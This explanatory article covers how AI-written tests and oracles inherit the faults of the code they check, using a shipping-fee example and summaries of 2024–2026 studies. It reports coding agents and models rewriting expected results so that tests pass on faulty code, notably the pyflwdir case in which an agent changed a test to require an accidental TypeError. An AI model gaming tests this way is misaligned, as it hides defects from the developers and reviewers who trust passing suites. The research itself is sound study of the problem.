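# AI-generated tests, fuzz harnesses and oracles that inherit the assumptions of the design they check

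## What tests, fuzz harnesses and oracles do, with one example

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it behaves as it should. A test has an input and an oracle, which is whatever determines whether the program's output on that input is correct. In everyday tests the oracle is usually an assertion, a line of code that states a condition, such as "the result equals 5", and makes the test fail if the condition is false.

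Programmers used to write both parts by hand or generate them with a search tool. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind coding assistants, now write whole test suites, often for code the same model has just produced. Someone has to choose the inputs and decide what counts as a correct result, so running a program isn't an impartial check on it. A model that has read the code, or that misunderstands the task in the same way as the code's author, can repeat the author's mistake in the tests, which then all pass.

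Expected results are the harder part to get right. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues use "oracle problem" to mean the challenge of telling correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour on a given input. Researchers have worked on generating inputs automatically for decades, but that work doesn't provide the expected outputs. Anyone can supply the answer for a function that adds two numbers, but working it out by hand for a payroll system or a climate model may take a lot of work. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct, but in general no practical oracle is both.

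An oracle can base its verdict on the specification, which states what the program should do, as distinct from what its code does. It can also use the code's present behaviour, as in a regression test, which records the program's current answer and requires the same answer from then on. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a review of 83 studies, point out that this kind of oracle catches later changes but misses any bug that is already there. A third source is a general rule that holds for almost any program, such as "must not crash". Mughal and Bilal list others, including a separate implementation of the same program, a person's judgement, and what the model learned in training.

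### The shipping fee

Take an online shop with one rule about shipping. Under the specification, orders of 100 euros or more ship free and all others pay 5 euros. The code is one line of Python:

```
def fee(total):
    return 0 if total > 100 else 5
```

The code has `>` where it needs `>=`. It correctly charges nothing for shipping on a 150-euro order and 5 euros on a 50-euro order, but it also charges 5 euros on an order of exactly 100 euros, which should ship free.

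A test's quality depends on how it behaves on this fault. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) classify a test by running it on both the faulty code and a correct version. The test can pass or fail each run, which gives four classes, and one assertion about the shipping fee illustrates each class.

| Assertion | On the faulty code | On the correct code | Class |
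|---|---|---|---|
| `fee(100) == 0` | fails | passes | fault-revealing |
| `fee(100) == 5` | passes | fails | fault-enforcing |
| `fee(150) == 0` | passes | passes | weak |
| `fee(50) == 0` | fails | fails | invalid |

Testers hope for the fault-revealing test. The fault-enforcing test is harmful because it passes now and will fail when somebody repairs the function, which makes the repair look like the mistake. The weak test provides no evidence about this fault, though it may catch another one later. The invalid test gets the shop's rule wrong, since an order of 50 euros does pay 5. Both `fee(100) == 5` and `fee(50) == 0` contain a false oracle, meaning an incorrect expected result, but the invalid test's error is visible immediately because the test fails on the current code.

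Sorting tests this way requires a correct version of the program, which testers don't have in practice. When a model first writes `fee(100) == 5` and `fee(150) == 0`, both pass, so a tester can't tell them apart by running them.

Charoosaei and Richter's team had correct versions of the code because they planted the faults themselves. They took 145 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and made small changes to the code that the projects' own tests did not detect. They then had an LLM write tests for the altered code without showing it the original. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the generated tests enforced the planted fault and 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Nearly all the rest were weak or invalid. Planted faults are a substitute for programmers' real mistakes and may differ from them. The model also had up to six rounds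 to revise each test until it passed on the faulty code, which pushes the tests towards agreement with that code. The team took this procedure from existing test generators, so the figures give a fair picture of how such tools work. They are less informative about what a model could do under other instructions.

A further distinction separates the work of the input from the work of the oracle. An input triggers a fault when the faulty program's output differs from the correct one. A test detects the fault only if its oracle also notices. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, write this as

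detected(f, t) ⇔ triggered(f, t) and output(f, t) ≠ oracle(t)

where f is the fault, t the test, and oracle(t) the result that the test expects. Only an input of exactly 100 triggers the shipping fault. The assertion `fee(100) == 5` triggers it and then approves the wrong answer. So does the loose assertion `fee(100) >= 0`, which is a weak test: it passes on both versions, although its input is the right one. `fee(150) == 0` never gets near the fault at all.

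Tests can trigger many more faults than they detect. Hamidi and colleagues had five LLMs write programs for tasks from four standard benchmarks, compared the programs with reference implementations (versions taken as correct), and collected more than 6,000 faulty ones. Depending on the criterion for choosing tests, the suites of generated tests triggered between 32% and 39% of the faults on average but detected only about 1% to 2%. The researchers had first discarded the faults that almost any test reveals, then kept only the most difficult one for each task. This selection partly explains the low triggering rate, but not why the tests failed to detect nearly all the faults they triggered, which the researchers attribute to the oracles.

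### Coverage, fuzzing and sanitizers

Testers commonly judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of the program that the tests execute. Statement coverage counts the statements that run at least once. Branch coverage is stricter and asks that each decision in the code come out both ways. For the shipping fee, `fee(150) == 0` and `fee(50) == 5` together reach 100% on either measure, and the fault at 100 survives them. Coverage also ignores the oracle altogether: delete every assertion from a suite and, as long as the same calls remain, its coverage stays the same. (Mutation testing, which makes small deliberate changes to the program and counts how many of them the tests notice, is an attempt to do better.)

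Test suites written by people have such gaps too. *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores* (2026) examined developers' suites with high coverage and classified the behaviours they left untested. The most common included exceptions that a method should raise, side effects on stored data, and the handling of null or empty inputs.

A fuzzer runs a program on very many machine-generated inputs, rather than inputs the tester chooses individually, and checks for crashes or other violations. *libFuzzer*, which works with the LLVM project's C and C++ compiler, is coverage-guided. It starts from sample inputs, alters them at random, and keeps any altered input that reaches code no earlier input had reached.

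A fuzzer produces raw bytes, which most functions do not accept. The fuzz harness is the code that turns those bytes into calls on the program under test. For a C version of `fee`, the harness might read the first four bytes as a whole number and pass it on as the total. LLVM advises that a harness should tolerate any input, including empty, huge and malformed ones. How the harness is written limits which inputs the fuzzer can try. If this one reads the four bytes as an unsigned number, no negative total will reach `fee`, however long the fuzzer runs.

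Many memory errors do not crash a program immediately. The program may read past the end of an array and carry on with whatever it found there. A sanitizer is code added to a program to report such errors as it runs. Clang's *AddressSanitizer*, for example, adds checks during compilation that catch out-of-bounds accesses and the use of freed memory, and typically halves the program's speed. Testers usually combine a sanitizer with a fuzzer.

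Ordinary fuzzing uses a general rule as its oracle, which Barr and colleagues call an implicit oracle. The rule needs no specification or knowledge of the subject and applies to nearly every program, so a fuzzer can check millions of inputs without anyone working out the expected answers. Barr and colleagues mention exceptions, such as programs designed to find crashes, for which crashing may be the desired behaviour. The rule cannot detect a wrong answer that looks normal. A fuzzer could call `fee(100)` a thousand times, trigger the fault every time and report nothing, because 5 is an ordinary number.

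### How a design assumption reaches the tests

A design assumption is something the designer took for granted about inputs, use or correct behaviour, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Tests can inherit it through copying, a shared misreading of the specification, or omission, and a remedy for one of these may do nothing for another.

A test inherits the code's assumptions most directly when its writer copies the code's behavior. The writer reads or runs the code, sees that `fee(100)` gives 5, and makes 5 the expected result. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) describes the outcome as faulty code and tests that are consistent with each other, so that the tests mask the defect they should expose. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) records a case from the Python library pyflwdir in which this happened to a test that began well. A coding agent (a model that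 can run programs and edit files) had written a sensible test, which required the river-depth function to raise a ValueError naming certain inputs if they were missing. The source code contained a check for this situation, but when the test ran, the program failed further on, with a TypeError from trying to subtract one missing value from another. The agent then rewrote the test to require the TypeError. Its final suite reported 59 passing tests, including this one, which required an accidental error where the developers had intended a clear message.

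A tester can repeat the programmer's misreading without seeing the code. Suppose the programmer took "100 euros or more" to mean "more than 100 euros", and the tester, working from the specification alone, reads it the same way. The tester will write `fee(100) == 5`, the same assertion that copying the expected value from the code would produce, and nothing in the test file shows which of the two happened. Hiding the code from the test writer prevents copying but not misreading. The shop's rule is fairly clear, but real specifications often are not. Hamidi and colleagues name under-specified prompts and ambiguous or contradictory descriptions among the usual origins of errors in LLM-written code, and a model that writes tests from the same description has to resolve the same ambiguity. If two readers make the same mistakes more often than chance would produce, their failures are correlated.

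Omission concerns inputs that nobody considered. The shop records a refund as an order with a negative total, so a returned purchase of 120 euros is entered as −120. The function charges 5 euros for shipping it, and replacing `>` with `>=` does not change that. The code also matches the literal specification, because −120 is not "100 or more" and all other orders pay 5. Even a careful tester who derived the expected result from the specification would write `fee(-120) == 5`, and the test would pass. Nobody has decided whether the shop should charge shipping on refunds, and comparing the code with the specification will not reveal that.

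Engineers who build safety systems for industrial plants know this problem well. *What was Said, What was not Said* (2025) warns that if a safety specification omits a necessary requirement, the design will not cover it, so nobody will examine it during verification either. Some evidence also suggests that language models leave out the inputs that matter in the refund case. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) examined which boundary values generated tests exercise and found negative and empty inputs among the least covered, whichever model or prompting strategy produced the tests. To check whether complicated code was the cause, the researchers repeated the analysis with two models on 700 simple functions and found the same gaps. The simplicity of `fee` therefore offers little protection.

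### Why this matters to an assessor

Tests are useful to anyone who has to judge a program they didn't write, such as a code reviewer, an auditor or a customer, because running a test takes no expert judgement. The computer evaluates `fee(100)`, compares the result with the expected value, 5, and reports whether they match. A persuasive explanation of the code can't change that result, which is an advantage over asking a model whether the code looks right. But a model may have chosen both the input and the expected value. A passing suite shows only that the program does what the test writer expected, on the inputs the test writer thought of.

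This division of labour is usual in research. In 65 of the 83 studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, the LLM wrote the oracle and the verdict came from another mechanism, most often simply executing an assertion. The main basis for the oracle was a written description of intended behaviour in 35 studies, the code or its existing tests in 17, and the model's own knowledge alone in another 17. Just over half of the studies reached their verdicts without any specification. These counts cover published methods and don't show how companies test, but Mughal and Bilal's advice to ask what one would cite to defend an oracle's verdict still applies. One can defend `fee(100) == 0` by citing the sentence about orders of 100 euros or more, whereas the only support for `fee(100) == 5` is the code or a misreading.

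A passing run also doesn't show whether a test can fail. The ploeh blog post *On epistemological soundness of using LLMs to generate automated tests* argues that tests work best when "you have seen them fail", and that a programmer who has a model write tests for finished code skips this step. A tautological assertion such as `fee(100) == fee(100)` always passes, and a reviewer may miss one in a long file. The test-generation paper *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) names over-trust as the main risk of its own work, since people can easily take a passing suite for proof that the code is correct.

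This predates language models. EvoSuite, which generates tests for Java classes by searching for high coverage, adds assertions that its website says "concisely summarize the current behavior" of the class. Randoop, which builds Java tests from pseudo-random sequences of calls, writes error-revealing tests and regression tests to separate files. According to the Randoop manual (2024), the error-revealing tests check general contracts, such as that every object must equal itself, while the regression tests "assert the current behavior of the code under test". By default, Randoop treats any exception as correct behaviour, because it cannot determine which inputs a method is allowed to reject. Either tool could produce `fee(100) == 5` from a Java version of the shipping function.

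Researchers also noticed early on that such tests can look better than they are. *Does Automated White-Box Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* (Fraser, Staats and colleagues, 2013) reports a controlled experiment with 49 people, some of whom wrote tests by hand while the others used EvoSuite. The tool raised code coverage by up to 300%, but the people using it did not find measurably more bugs.

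Unlike these tools, a language model can read the sentence about orders of 100 euros or more and derive `fee(100) == 0` from it. It is also much better at making a copied result look deliberate. Randoop's own example of a regression test is named `test10` and has variables called `var0` and `var1`, so few people would take it for a statement of what the program should do. A model is more likely to name its test `test_order_of_exactly_100_pays_shipping`.

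## Deciding whether the model that writes the tests may read the code

Anyone who asks a model for tests has to choose whether to put the specification, the code, or both in the prompt. Most test generators include the code, partly because the model needs the function's name, parameters and types to write a test that compiles. The code's branches also suggest inputs that the specification may not mention. If `fee` had a separate branch for orders above 10,000 euros, a tester who hadn't read the code would probably not try 10,001. And many programs have no written specification.

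But code also supplies outputs, including wrong ones such as the 5 euros that `fee` charges on an order of exactly 100. Specifications contain mistakes too, and Mughal and Bilal point out that a defective one may in practice deserve less trust than a well-validated reference implementation. In the most direct experiment on the question, giving the model both the code and the specification so that it could notice where they disagree barely helped.

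### Three prompts for the same faulty programs

The experiment comes from *On the risk of coding before testing*, a July 2026 paper by three researchers at the University of Luxembourg. They needed programs with realistic faults, so they had models write the programs. The tasks came from three Python benchmarks: HumanEval+ (164 problems), MBPP (974 short, mostly introductory exercises) and BigCodeBench (1,140 tasks that are more realistic and draw on 139 libraries). Each task has a description, a reference implementation and a set of tests.

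Five models wrote ten solutions per task: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The researchers kept the solutions that ran normally but gave a wrong answer on at least one benchmark test. They discarded any that failed more than half the tests, since most suites would catch those. If a task still had several faulty solutions, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests.

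The models then wrote tests for these programs from the task description alone, from the description and the faulty code, or from the faulty code alone. Each attempt began in a fresh session. Test generators usually run each new test and return any errors to the model for repair, but the researchers allowed repairs only for compilation errors. This avoided pushing the models towards the faulty program's answers, as happened in the experiment by Charoosaei and colleagues. The researchers counted a fault as detected if at least one test was fault-revealing, using the reference implementation as the correct version.

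All five models detected the most faults when they had only the description. Adding the faulty code lowered the detection rate by an average of 13.2 percentage points. Once the code was in the prompt, the description made almost no difference. Removing it lowered the rate by only another 1.9 points, a change that was not statistically significant for any model.

A second comparison imitates a way people use coding assistants, asking for a function and then for tests of it in the same conversation. The researchers placed the faulty program in the conversation as the model's own earlier answer and requested tests. These tests detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests from a fresh conversation that contained only the task description. The paper calls the fresh conversation a "test-driven" workflow, although the faulty program already existed and was only hidden from the model.

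The differences that the paper gives with a percent sign must be percentage points, not relative changes. It describes the step from about 14% to 25% as 11.7% more faults, whereas the relative increase would be nearly 80%. At those rates, continuing the conversation lost more than two-fifths of the faults that the same models could otherwise have found.

The researchers also tried three common prompting techniques while still giving the models the code. In the first, the model summarises the code before writing tests. In the second, chain-of-thought prompting, it first reasons in writing about the expected behaviour. In the third, self-verification (the paper calls it chain-of-verification), it drafts tests and then answers questions meant to expose mistakes in them. The table shows how many percentage points each model's fault detection fell compared with when it had only the description.

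| Model | Description and code | Summary first | Chain-of-thought | Self-verification | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 |
| Average | 13.2 | 15.5 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.7 |

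All the losses are statistically significant, and none of the techniques removed them. Each figure in the bottom row is the average of the five above it. The paper gives averages of 13.4 for chain-of-thought and 11.7 for the continuing conversation, each a point lower than the average of its per-model figures. This difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

Benchmark descriptions are clearer than most real ones, so the researchers repeated the comparison on MBPP with three weakened versions of each description: one under-specified, one with vaguer words and one with altered syntax and formatting. Tests written from these versions still detected 14.0, 11.6 and 10.6 points more faults than tests written with the code in view. This is encouraging, but MBPP consists of short, familiar exercises, and a model can often guess what a vague description leaves out. Guessing would be much harder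 with a vague description of one shop's shipping rules.

### Why the loss lies in the assertions

Neither the number of tests nor line coverage explains why tests written from the descriptions did better. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 4,374 tests from the descriptions and 7,789 with self-verification, and the smaller set detected more faults. Line coverage was between 95% and just over 99% under almost every condition, and fell below 95% mainly when the model had only the code.

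Tests written from the description alone often triggered the fewest faults, yet they detected the most. This is hard to explain unless their expected results were right more often, but that is an inference, because the researchers did not check the assertions individually. The triggering rates also suggest that seeing the code helped the models choose inputs.

An earlier study, *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), also found that the errors were mostly in the expected results rather than the inputs. Among GPT-4's incorrect tests on HumanEval, the expected result caused the error in 99% of those written from the description alone and 98% of those written from the description and faulty code.

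Hamidi and colleagues tried to repair only the expected results in generated tests that already triggered a fault. They removed the assertions and had a model write new ones from the task description, without seeing the code. The largest gain was on BigCodeBench programs written by GPT-5-mini, where the original suites triggered 77% of the faults but detected 1%, and the new assertions raised detection to 28.6%. Most gains were far smaller, about 6.6 points on average.

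Oddly, these gains appear only in suites that the researchers had selected by mutation testing, and not at all in suites selected by coverage. The paper's explanation for the lack of improvement is that only the assertions changed, but that was equally true of the suites that improved. The direction of the result agrees with *On the risk of coding before testing*, but its size is uncertain. Even the best case left most of the triggered faults undetected, so hiding the code does not guarantee a correct expected result.

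### What researchers had found in 2024

Models' tendency to follow the code was known two years earlier. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) had four models write and judge assertions. They used Java code from 24 open-source projects and planted faults in copies of it. They gave each model a correct assertion with either the correct code or the faulty copy. The verdict should be the same both times, because the intended behaviour is the same. But GPT-4o-mini, when given the whole class, accepted 60% of the correct assertions alongside correct code and only 47% alongside faulty code. One model's justification for such a rejection was that the method "is expected to return -2", a value it had taken from the implementation.

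A later revision of the paper repeats the test with GPT-5-mini, which reasons before it answers. With the whole class in view, its accuracy fell from 92% to 65%. It was a better judge than the earlier model, but it also had more accuracy to lose. In a separate trial, the researchers warned GPT-4o-mini that the code might be buggy, but it still judged by the implementation.

Descriptive names did help: accuracy fell by up to 15 points when the researchers replaced test and variable names with labels such as `test0` and `var0`. A test name like `shouldThrowForExistingPath` contains a small part of the specification, and the models used it.

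In *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, Mathews and Nagappan (2024) tried three tools that programmers were using at the time, GitHub Copilot, CoverAgent and CoverUp, on 287 faulty programs that students had written for four introductory assignments. Of CoverAgent's final suites, 59.6% passed on the faulty program and failed on the reference solution. The share was 68.1% for CoverUp, though it produced a final suite for only 91 of the programs.

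Of Copilot's suites, 4.2% enforced the fault and 67.6% revealed it. All three tools had read the faulty code, so reading it cannot explain why Copilot's results were so different from those of CoverAgent and CoverUp. Those two tools keep only tests that pass on the current code, while Copilot did not run its tests. Copilot's result also shows that a model can read faulty code and still write correct expected results, at least for beginners' exercises whose purpose is easy to recognise.

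Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence against always hiding the code. They compared prompts with and without a description, and with correct, faulty or no code, on eleven models. Given only the description, GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo wrote tests that detected about 88% of the faulty programs, averaged over three benchmarks. Adding the faulty program to the prompt lowered this only to about 87%. With the faulty program and no description, the tests detected only about half. For these two models the description largely made up for the faulty code, whereas in *On the risk of coding before testing* it hardly helped.

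The choice of faults probably explains much of this conflict. Huang and colleagues picked a faulty program at random for each task, and if tests detect 88% of such programs, most of the faults are easy to find. The 2026 experiment left out the easy ones. A model may well notice an obvious clash between description and code and still miss a `>` that should be `>=`. Even with GPT-4-turbo, the share of tests that passed on correct code fell from 79% to 63% when the model saw the faulty program, which would have left more wrong tests to sort out.

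In the same study, across all eleven models, tests written from the description and correct code detected 47% of a separate set of faulty programs. Tests written from the description alone detected 41%, and those written from the description and faulty code detected 38%. Regression testing resembles the first case, because the code already works and the tests are meant to catch later mistakes, so it makes sense to include the code in the prompt. For new code that nobody has checked, it is safer to leave the code out.

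### Stronger models and real bugs

The five models in *On the risk of coding before testing* are small or mid-sized, and better models might read faulty code more critically. Huang and colleagues found little sign of this among 2024 models. On MBPP, a model's skill at writing correct code did not predict how badly faulty code affected its tests.

A more recent study, *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026), used stronger models. It covers eleven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok-4, and 233 real bugs from 17 Java projects in Defects4J, which holds the faulty and repaired versions of each program. The researchers ran every generated test on both versions. Faulty code in the prompt significantly increased the number of fault-enforcing tests, which they call "misguided", and reduced the number of tests that exposed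 the bug.

One of the bugs is in a method that should report whether two pieces of text have the same contents. In Java, text can be stored in several types of object, and the faulty version returned false whenever the types differed. A model that read this version wrote a test requiring the wrong answer.

The researchers' remedy is useful where no specification exists. A model reads the code and writes a short description of what the method is meant to do, under instructions not to quote the code because it might be buggy. That description replaces the method's code in the prompt for the tests. In the text-comparison example, the new description stated the intended behaviour, and the resulting test exposed the bug. For faulty methods, adding the description without removing the code did not help much. On correct code, the remedy left compilation failures, false alarms and coverage about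 the same.

This is consistent with the poor result for summaries in the table above, where the model could still read the code and the summaries were compared with a genuine task description. A description that a model reconstructs from code can work better than the code itself but less well than one written independently. It can also repeat a fault in the code. But a person can read the description before any tests exist, and someone who knows the shop's rule would probably spot a mistake such as "orders above 100 euros ship free" more quickly in a sentence than in a file of assertions.

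Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok-4 all date from 2025. No comparable test of the strongest models of late 2026 appears to exist, so the size of the effect in those models is unknown.

### Tests from requirements alone

Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, had five models write test oracles without seeing the code. They chose ten real bugs from the Defects4J project Lang, compared each faulty version with its repair, and wrote in everyday language what the program should do. Each model received this requirement and the method's signature, but no sample inputs and outputs, and wrote a Java oracle that could judge inputs it had not seen. The researchers compared each oracle's answers with those of an oracle they had written themselves and with those of the actual program.

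DeepSeek-V3 did best, agreeing with the researchers' oracle on 89% of inputs and with the program on 86%. Llama-3, Qwen-3 and Mistral-7B also agreed with the oracle more than with the program, by two or three points. Gemma-3n did not, though part of the paper's discussion overlooks this. Results varied widely from bug to bug. All five models were perfect on a time-zone bug, and all did badly on one that involved choosing a number type by counting digits.

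The researchers call this study a pilot, and ten bugs from a single project are too few to settle much. Differences of two or three points could easily disappear in a larger sample. The requirements came from the repairs, so they described exactly the behaviour that had gone wrong. Requirements written before anyone knew of the bug would seldom be so specific to it. It is also unclear whether "the program" in the comparison was the faulty or the repaired version. If it was the repaired one, disagreeing with it should not count in an oracle's favour. The study does show that several models can write a usable oracle from a requirement and a signature, without seeing the method's body.

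The accuracy of such expected results depends heavily on the model. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) compared expected outputs from two small Qwen models with the answers that several accepted solutions agreed on. Between 28% and 59% matched, depending on the model and the set of tasks. When a test written by such a model fails, the test is about as likely to be wrong as the code.

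### Expected results first, then the code

In test-driven development, a long-standing practice, programmers write the tests before the code exists, so they have no code to read. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) tried several versions of this practice with two coding agents on 20 web applications. With the MiniMax M3 model, every version produced better applications on average than the same agent did without test-driven development. With Qwen3.5, wrong test verdicts led the agent to make unnecessary repairs. The study measured the finished applications, not the faults that the tests found, so it supports writing tests first only indirectly.

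Where the code already exists, a tester can get much of the same protection by controlling what the model sees and when. For the shipping fee, the tester would first give the model the shop's rule and the signature `fee(total)`, without the body. The model would then write its inputs and expected results, and the tester would save them before the model sees the code. This requires a new conversation, because if the model wrote the function earlier in the same one, the code is still in its context.

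The tester then shows the code to a model and asks only for further inputs. The model might propose 99.99, 100 and 100.01 because the code makes a comparison with 100, and −120 because the code doesn't check the sign of `total`. Someone working from the shop's rule would probably not have thought of −120. The tester takes these inputs back to a conversation that contains the rule but no code, and gets the expected results there. Hamidi and colleagues' repair experiment worked in much the same way, with modest gains, but nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence.

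It helps if the model cites the sentence in the specification behind each expected result and can say when the specification doesn't determine one. For an order of exactly 100 euros, it can cite the rule and expect 0. The test then fails, and the tester should check the rule to decide whether the test or the code is wrong. A model that can see the code, if given the failure, may change the 0 to a 5. For the refund of −120, the tester should leave the expected result blank until someone at the shop has decided whether refunds carry a shipping charge.

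## Deciding which generated tests to keep

A model can write more tests than people want to read, and many of them don't work. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) found that only about half the tests from a plain prompt passed. Test generators therefore run the tests and discard some before a person sees them. Most keep only the tests that pass, which removes broken tests but also removes any test that fails because the current code has a fault.

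### The usual loop

The tool prompts a model for a test, then compiles and runs it. If the test fails, the tool sends the error message back to the model for repair, and discards the test after a few unsuccessful attempts. If the test passes, the tool measures coverage and keeps the test only if it runs code that the existing tests miss.

*Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024) describes TestGen-LLM, an early industrial tool that adds tests to test classes (groups of related tests) Meta's engineers have already written. It discards any new test that doesn't build. It then runs each remaining test five times and discards any that fails even once, which also removes "flaky" tests that pass and fail at random. Finally, it discards tests that execute no new lines of code. In a trial on 86 components of Instagram, the tool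 generated at least one test that built for 75% of the test classes, at least one that also passed reliably for 57%, and at least one that added coverage as well for 25%. When Meta used the tool more widely in late 2023, engineers accepted 73% of its proposals.

The paper acknowledges that a failing test may have revealed a fault. A wrong assertion is more likely, though, and TestGen-LLM can't distinguish the two without a person, so it discards the test. This is reasonable because Meta wanted regression tests, and a test that fails today can't serve as one. But it is risky to treat the resulting suite as evidence that the existing behaviour is right.

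The coverage filter does little to reduce this danger. One of TestGen-LLM's first 17 proposals had a "TODO" comment in place of any assertion. It passed and raised coverage, and only the reviewing engineer rejected it. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage correlated at least moderately with bug detection for tests that models had generated from correct code, but did not reliably indicate bug detection for tests generated from faulty code.

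Some tools apply the rule to whole batches. *CoverUp* (2024) describes a tool of the same name that rejects every test in a model's response if any one of them fails, so a test that reveals a fault can cause several sound tests to be discarded with it. Coding agents often have no fixed filter and run and repair their tests until they all pass. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* found that agents made no attempt to measure coverage in 56% of runs, and that in 11% of runs the final suite kept a test whose expected result had become wrong during the run.

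### The loop applied to the shipping fee

Suppose the shop's test suite contains only `fee(150) == 0`, and the tool measures branch coverage. The model generates `fee(100) == 0` from the shop's rule. The function returns 5, so the test fails, and the tool sends the model an error message with the expected value, 0, and the actual value, 5. The model then changes the expected value to 5. The new test, `fee(100) == 5`, passes every time. It also covers the branch that charges shipping, which the existing test doesn't, so the tool keeps it.

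A tool that discards failing tests without repairing them would also lose `fee(100) == 0`. If the model then proposed `fee(100) == 5` on its own, perhaps after reading the code, the tool would accept it. If the model later proposed `fee(50) == 5`, which is correct, the tool would drop it because the test with the 100-euro order already covers the same branch.

`fee(100) == 0` and `fee(100) == 5` have the same coverage because both run the same code. They differ only in whether they pass, and the rule keeps the wrong one. By definition, a test that passes on faulty code is either weak or fault-enforcing, and a test that fails on it is either fault-revealing or invalid. Keeping only passing tests therefore removes every fault-revealing test, however good the model is.

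*Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, a 2023 survey, warned that tests which record wrong behaviour tend to inhibit repairs. It also described a problem with the alternative of having people examine every failing test. If most of the failures are false alarms, the effort may outweigh the benefit of finding the bugs.

### Planted faults in SciPy, Qiskit and pandas

Charoosaei and colleagues measured how often the usual rule locks a fault into a project's tests. They used 145 pull requests, 50 from SciPy, 50 from Qiskit and 45 from pandas, all with changes that the existing tests did not fully cover. From these they made 60,780 altered copies of the code, each with one small change to an operator, a constant or a returned value, such as replacing `>=` with `>`.

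They then discarded any copy that failed the project's own tests, reasoning that a developer would have noticed the change and not merged the code. About 31,500 copies survived. Some of these behaved exactly like the original and so contained no fault. To find the real faults, the researchers showed a model the original and altered functions and gave it up to eight attempts to write a test that distinguished them. It succeeded for 17,538 copies.

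The researchers generated the tests with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. They gave it the faulty code, the code from before the pull request, and the differences between them. They kept tests that still failed after the sixth and last round of revision, which an ordinary tool would have discarded. The results include fault-revealing tests only because the researchers kept these failing ones.

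| Class | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 90 (2.6%) | 81 (2.4%) | 455 (4.8%) |
| Fault-enforcing | 587 (16.9%) | 281 (8.4%) | 1,614 (16.9%) |
| Weak | 2,251 (64.6%) | 2,333 (69.5%) | 3,961 (41.4%) |
| Invalid | 555 (15.9%) | 660 (19.7%) | 3,548 (37.0%) |
| All tests | 3,483 | 3,355 | 9,578 |

An ordinary tool would have kept only the fault-enforcing and weak tests. Of these, 21% enforced the fault in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas, all higher than the percentages in the table. The tool would have discarded 626 fault-revealing tests, which is a lot of useful evidence to lose, along with 4,763 invalid ones. Fault-revealing tests made up between 11% and 14% of the discarded tests, depending on the project, so finding each one would have meant examining seven to nine failures.

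The results varied widely between pull requests. In 92 of the 145, at least one planted fault led to a fault-enforcing test. For SciPy, the 95% confidence interval for the fault-enforcing share runs from 8.4% to 26.2%. It is much more certain that fault-enforcing tests are more common than fault-revealing ones, since they outnumbered them by at least 3.5 to 1 in every project.

In one example, code from a SciPy pull request checks whether an optimizer is missing. The planted fault inverted this check, so calling the function with its default settings raised an error. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a test that required the error. A reviewer who knew nothing about optimizers might still have wondered why the default settings should fail, but reviewers have no reason to look at a test that passes.

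Like this one, between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an exception, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-revealing tests. A reviewer with little time might start with tests that expect an error, although harmless tests may expect errors just as often. Exceptions do not explain the whole imbalance, because fault-enforcing tests were still 2.6 to 4.3 times as common as fault-revealing ones after all tests that expected an exception were excluded.

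### What happens to the tests later

Charoosaei and colleagues also followed 2,480 fault-enforcing tests through up to 49 later pull requests. Each time, they planted the same fault in the newer code and ran the test again. At the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still enforced their fault. Nearly all the others dropped out because developers rewrote the faulty code, which removed the fault without anyone detecting it. Only seven tests, all in pandas, began to detect their fault, in each case because a change elsewhere in the code made the fault cause a crash.

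These percentages are less surprising than they look, because a test's result usually stays the same if neither the test nor the fault changes. The results from the projects' own tests, which developers kept extending, are more informative. Those tests eventually caught the faults for 36% of the followed tests in SciPy, but for only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. The researchers had selected only faults that the suites missed at the start, so these figures measure how much the suites improved over a few months, not how good they were overall.

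In a further simulation, the researchers stepped through a project's later pull requests and, where they could, added one more fault and its fault-enforcing test at each, until as many as 24 faults were present at once. By the end, 83% to 92% of the faults still had a test enforcing them. The other faults changed a test's verdict in only 55 of nearly 45,000 runs, so they rarely exposed a test's wrong expectations. The projects' own tests individually caught between 14% and 30% of the accumulated faults, or at most 34% to 57% if failures that the researchers could not trace to a particular fault are included. The researchers describe the simulation as a deliberately adverse stress test, and real projects are unlikely to collect faults at this rate.

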